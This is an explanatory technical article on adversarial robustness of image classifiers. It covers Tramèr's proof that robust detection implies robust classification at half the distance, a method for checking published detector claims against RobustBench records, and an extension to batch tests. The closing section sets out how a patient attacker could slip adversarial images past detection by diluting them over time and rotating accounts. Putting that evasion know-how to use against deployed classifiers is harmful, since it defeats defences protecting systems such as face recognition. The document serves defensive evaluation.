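Tramèr treats the classifier and detector as one system g, which either returns a class or rejects the input. The system is robust on a clean input x of class y at distance ε if it meets two conditions:

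- it accepts x and labels it y,
- it either rejects or labels as y every input within distance ε of x.

A system's robust accuracy with detection is the share of clean inputs that meet both conditions. A false alarm on a clean input counts as an error, so a system that rejects everything scores zero.

From g, Tramèr builds a classifier h that never rejects. Given a possibly altered input x̂, it works as follows:

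1. Run g on x̂. If g returns a class, return that class.
2. If g rejects x̂, search for any input x′ within ε/2 of x̂ that g accepts, and return the class that g gives x′.
3. If no such input exists, return a random class.

If g is robust on x at distance ε, then h is correct on every x̂ within ε/2 of x. When g accepts x̂, its label must be y, because x̂ lies within ε of x. When g rejects x̂, the search cannot come back empty, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and g accepts it. The search may find some other input x′, but by the triangle inequality

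d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

where d is the distance between two inputs. Since x′ lies within ε of x and g accepts it, g must label it y. The robust accuracy of h at ε/2 is therefore at least as high as the robust accuracy with detection of g at ε.

Suppose the designers repair the flaw between 4 and 4.2 on the number line. The system is then robust at a distance of 5, because no class A input can reach 8 and no class B input can reach 2. The classifier h searches up to 2.5 on either side of its input.

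| Clean input | Altered input | Size of change | Range searched | Accepted inputs found | Answer of h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (class A) | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2 to 7 | 2 | A, correct |
| 8 (class B) | 6 | 2 | 3.5 to 8.5 | 8 to 8.5 | B, correct |
| 2 (class A) | 5.8 | 3.8 | 3.3 to 8.3 | 8 to 8.3 | B, wrong |

In the last row, the change exceeds 2.5 and h gives the wrong class, but g still rejects the altered input. Detection is easier here because it works at up to twice the distance. Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits each bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits in each group of three but correct only one.

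Conversely, a defender with a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can build a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting any input that has a differently classified point within ε/2 of it. If this detector accepted an altered input x̂, within ε of the clean input x, with the wrong class, every point within ε/2 of x̂ would also have that wrong class, including the midpoint between x and x̂. The midpoint is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier would not be robust on x.

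This second construction reduces clean accuracy more than the first. The detector accepts a clean input only if the classifier assigns the same label to every point within ε/2 of it, so the detector's clean accuracy falls to the classifier's robust accuracy.

The reduction also transfers impossibility results. If no classifier for some task can reach a given robust accuracy at ε without losing clean accuracy, no detector can reach it at 2ε either. (Tramèr's text gives this last distance as ε/2, but the theorem yields 2ε.)

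### The cost of the search

The classifier h may be impossible to run in practice. For a neural network, step 2 means searching thousands of dimensions for an accepted input, and no known method is guaranteed to find one in a reasonable time. A fast, robust detector could therefore exist even if no fast classifier were equally robust at half the distance.

The theorem still gives an explicit procedure for robust classification that needs no training data beyond what the detector used, whereas human vision suggests only that a robust classifier exists. Tramèr argues that data, more than computing power, seems to limit robustness. For example, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images while doing much worse on new ones. But he acknowledges that nobody knows whether a slow classifier could be much more robust than a fast one with the same data.

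Later evidence only partly fits this argument. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer et al., 2024) raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 by about three points, to 74%, using more computing power and 300 million synthetic images. Computing power can therefore produce useful data as well as larger models. But that computing power was used for training, whereas h would use it to search around each new input.

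The proof also requires a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality. Lₚ norms with p ≥ 1 satisfy it, but the size of an adversarial patch does not. Two small patches in opposite corners of an image each count as a small change, while a single patch covering both would fill the image. The theorem therefore does not apply to claims about detecting patches.

### Checking old claims

A defender can use the theorem to judge a detection claim without attacking the detector. Tramèr first converts the published error rates into a lower bound:

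robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − false positive rate − share of attacks missed − clean classification error

He then compares the result with the best known robust accuracy at half the budget, under the same norm. For example, in Raghuram and colleagues' test of their own adaptive attack on CIFAR-10, the detector misses 19% of attacks and flags 20% of clean images, and the classifier it protects is wrong on 5% of clean images. These figures give a bound of 56% on robust accuracy.

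| Detector | Images and norm | Budget | Implied by the detection claim | Best classifier at half the budget, as of Tramèr's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID, Ma and colleagues | MNIST, L2 | 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 | 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 | 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| NIC | CIFAR-10, L∞ | 4/255 | at least 96% | 85% |
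| Log-odds test | CIFAR-10, L∞ | 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

Of the 14 detectors that Tramèr examined, 12 had reported results that implied a classifier more robust than any then known. Either their designers had unknowingly made a breakthrough in robust classification, or they had tested against attacks that were too weak. Most had tested only against fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated their results as if they held against every attack. The comparison therefore doesn't apply to a detector that is claimed to detect only PGD.

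The check can only identify implausibly strong claims, so passing it is not evidence that a detector is robust. The log-odds test passed, for example, but attacks that imitate the logits of clean inputs evade it almost completely.

### Current robust accuracy

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects results from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks robust classifiers by accuracy under AutoAttack. Its newest entries date from 2024. The last column below gives the budget at which a detection claim can be compared directly with each record.

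| Images and budget | Clean accuracy | Best robust accuracy | Comparable detection budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ of 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 16/255 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 of 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ of 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 16/255 |
| ImageNet, L∞ of 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 8/255 |

All four records come from the method in *MeanSparse* (2024), which suppresses small variations of activations around their averages in an already robust network. On ImageNet, the method raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 59.56% to 62.12%. According to the paper, it masks gradients and adaptive attacks lower its robust accuracy slightly, so the records are probably a little too high.

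Suppose an ImageNet detector protects a classifier with 80% clean accuracy, flags 5% of clean images and misses 5% of attacks at 8/255. If those rates held for every attack at that size, they would imply at least 70% robust accuracy at 4/255, well above the record of 62.12%. A claim to have built such a detector should therefore get the same scrutiny as a claimed record in robust classification.

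RobustBench has no CIFAR-10 ranking at 4/255. The best accuracy at that budget must lie between 75.28%, the record at 8/255, and 95.23%, the highest clean accuracy among the robust classifiers in Bunzel's L∞ data. Interpolating between the top model's clean accuracy and its accuracy at 8/255 gives about 84%. This is only an estimate, but the older classifier in Tramèr's comparison declined at a similar pace, from 85% at 2/255 to 79% at 4/255.

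A detector at 8/255 with a 1% false positive rate and 1% missed attacks, paired with a 95% accurate classifier, would imply 93% robust accuracy, which is hard to believe given that estimate. NIC's detection claim at 4/255 implies at least 96% robust accuracy at 2/255, higher than the clean accuracy of every classifier in the CIFAR-10 L∞ ranking. The verifier of Vashagh and Razavi-Far does not raise this doubt, because its false positive rate of 5.55%, missed-attack rate of 57.23% and clean error of 7.02% imply only about 30% robust accuracy.

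*A Few Large Shifts* reports that, in its strongest result against adaptive attacks, a system with an adversarially trained classifier resisted more than 93% of attacks on correctly classified images, at a false positive rate of 5%. If that classifier had 93.6% clean accuracy, the system's robust accuracy with detection would be at least 82%, close to the estimated record for classification. Independent researchers should attack the system before anyone relies on a result this strong.

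Bartoldson and colleagues showed people CIFAR-10 images that AutoAttack had altered at 8/255 to fool their best model. From this small study, they estimated human accuracy at about 90%, because roughly one altered image in ten no longer fitted its original label. Their scaling laws also predict that classifiers will level off at about the same accuracy. A detection claim above 90% at 16/255 would imply a classifier that outperforms people on images altered at 8/255.

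Certified defences come with a proof that no perturbation within the budget can succeed, so weak attacks cannot inflate their reported robustness. In Tramèr's comparison, the best certified classifier had a robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. At twice those budgets, the classifier had 33% at 8/255 and the detector had 32% at 16/255. In both cases, the detector nearly matched the classifier at double the perturbation budget, which is close to the factor of two in the theorem.

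Detection can still be attractive because it leaves the original classifier in place, whereas the most robust ImageNet classifier is 12.2 percentage points less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary one. But the converse construction shows that robust detection can reduce accuracy too. A detector built this way from the CIFAR-10 record holder would protect against changes of 16/255 but reject at least 18% of clean images, those that the classifier labels correctly only when they are unaltered.

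### Whether the argument covers batches

Tramèr's theorem concerns single inputs, while a two-sample test is applied to a set of inputs. The following extension is an inference from his proof, not a result from the literature.

A batch of m images can be treated as one large input, with the distance between two batches defined as the largest distance between corresponding images. This distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the proof also applies to batches. Suppose a test accepts a clean batch and rejects every version altered within ε in which at least a fraction a of the labels are wrong. Given a batch altered by up to ε/2, searching for a nearby accepted batch would then recover labels of which less than a fraction a are wrong.

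How much this implies depends on a. If a test could reject every batch with even one wrong label, the search would classify every image correctly. If it could reject only batches in which all labels are wrong, the search would guarantee only one correct label per batch. USAD detected 90% of batches when 40% of the images were adversarial, at a budget of 4/255. Even if it did so against every attack, this would imply only that a slow classifier could correctly label somewhat more than 60% of the images in most batches at 2/255. Ordinary robust classifiers already do better, so high power on heavily attacked batches does not raise the suspicion that a similar detection rate on single images would.

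The extension also does not yield a robust classifier for single images, because its guarantee allows a few wrong labels in a batch. Batch detection is easier because it tolerates some successful attacks. If a defender placed one suspect image among 49 known clean ones and ran the search on that batch, the suspect image's label could be one of the wrong ones.

### Attackers who spread inputs over time

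A patient attacker can exploit that tolerance. Suppose a test needs c inputs to detect an attack when all of them are adversarial. If only a fraction a of the inputs are adversarial, the approximate rule for diluted batches implies that the test needs about c/a² inputs, of which c/a are adversarial. Halving the adversarial fraction therefore doubles the number of adversarial inputs that pass before the alarm and quadruples the waiting time.

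With c = 10 and 10,000 queries a day, an attacker who sends 100 adversarial images a day would go undetected for about ten days and send 1,000 images. At 50 a day, detection would take about 40 days and 2,000 images. An attacker who needs only one success, such as getting past a face recognition check, gains little from sending images slowly, because the attack may succeed before even a prompt alarm. Slow attacks are most useful to someone who needs many successes and has no deadline.

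A defender cannot solve this by collecting larger batches, because the clean images may also change over 40 days, and a test on a large enough batch will detect that change. If harmless drift moves the test statistic as much as a 0.5% share of adversarial images would, the test cannot reliably separate the two.

Testing each account's queries separately is more promising, because honest users then don't dilute the attacker's images. If the attacker sends them slowly from one account, the queue only takes longer to fill. But the attacker can open many accounts and abandon each one before it has sent enough queries to test.
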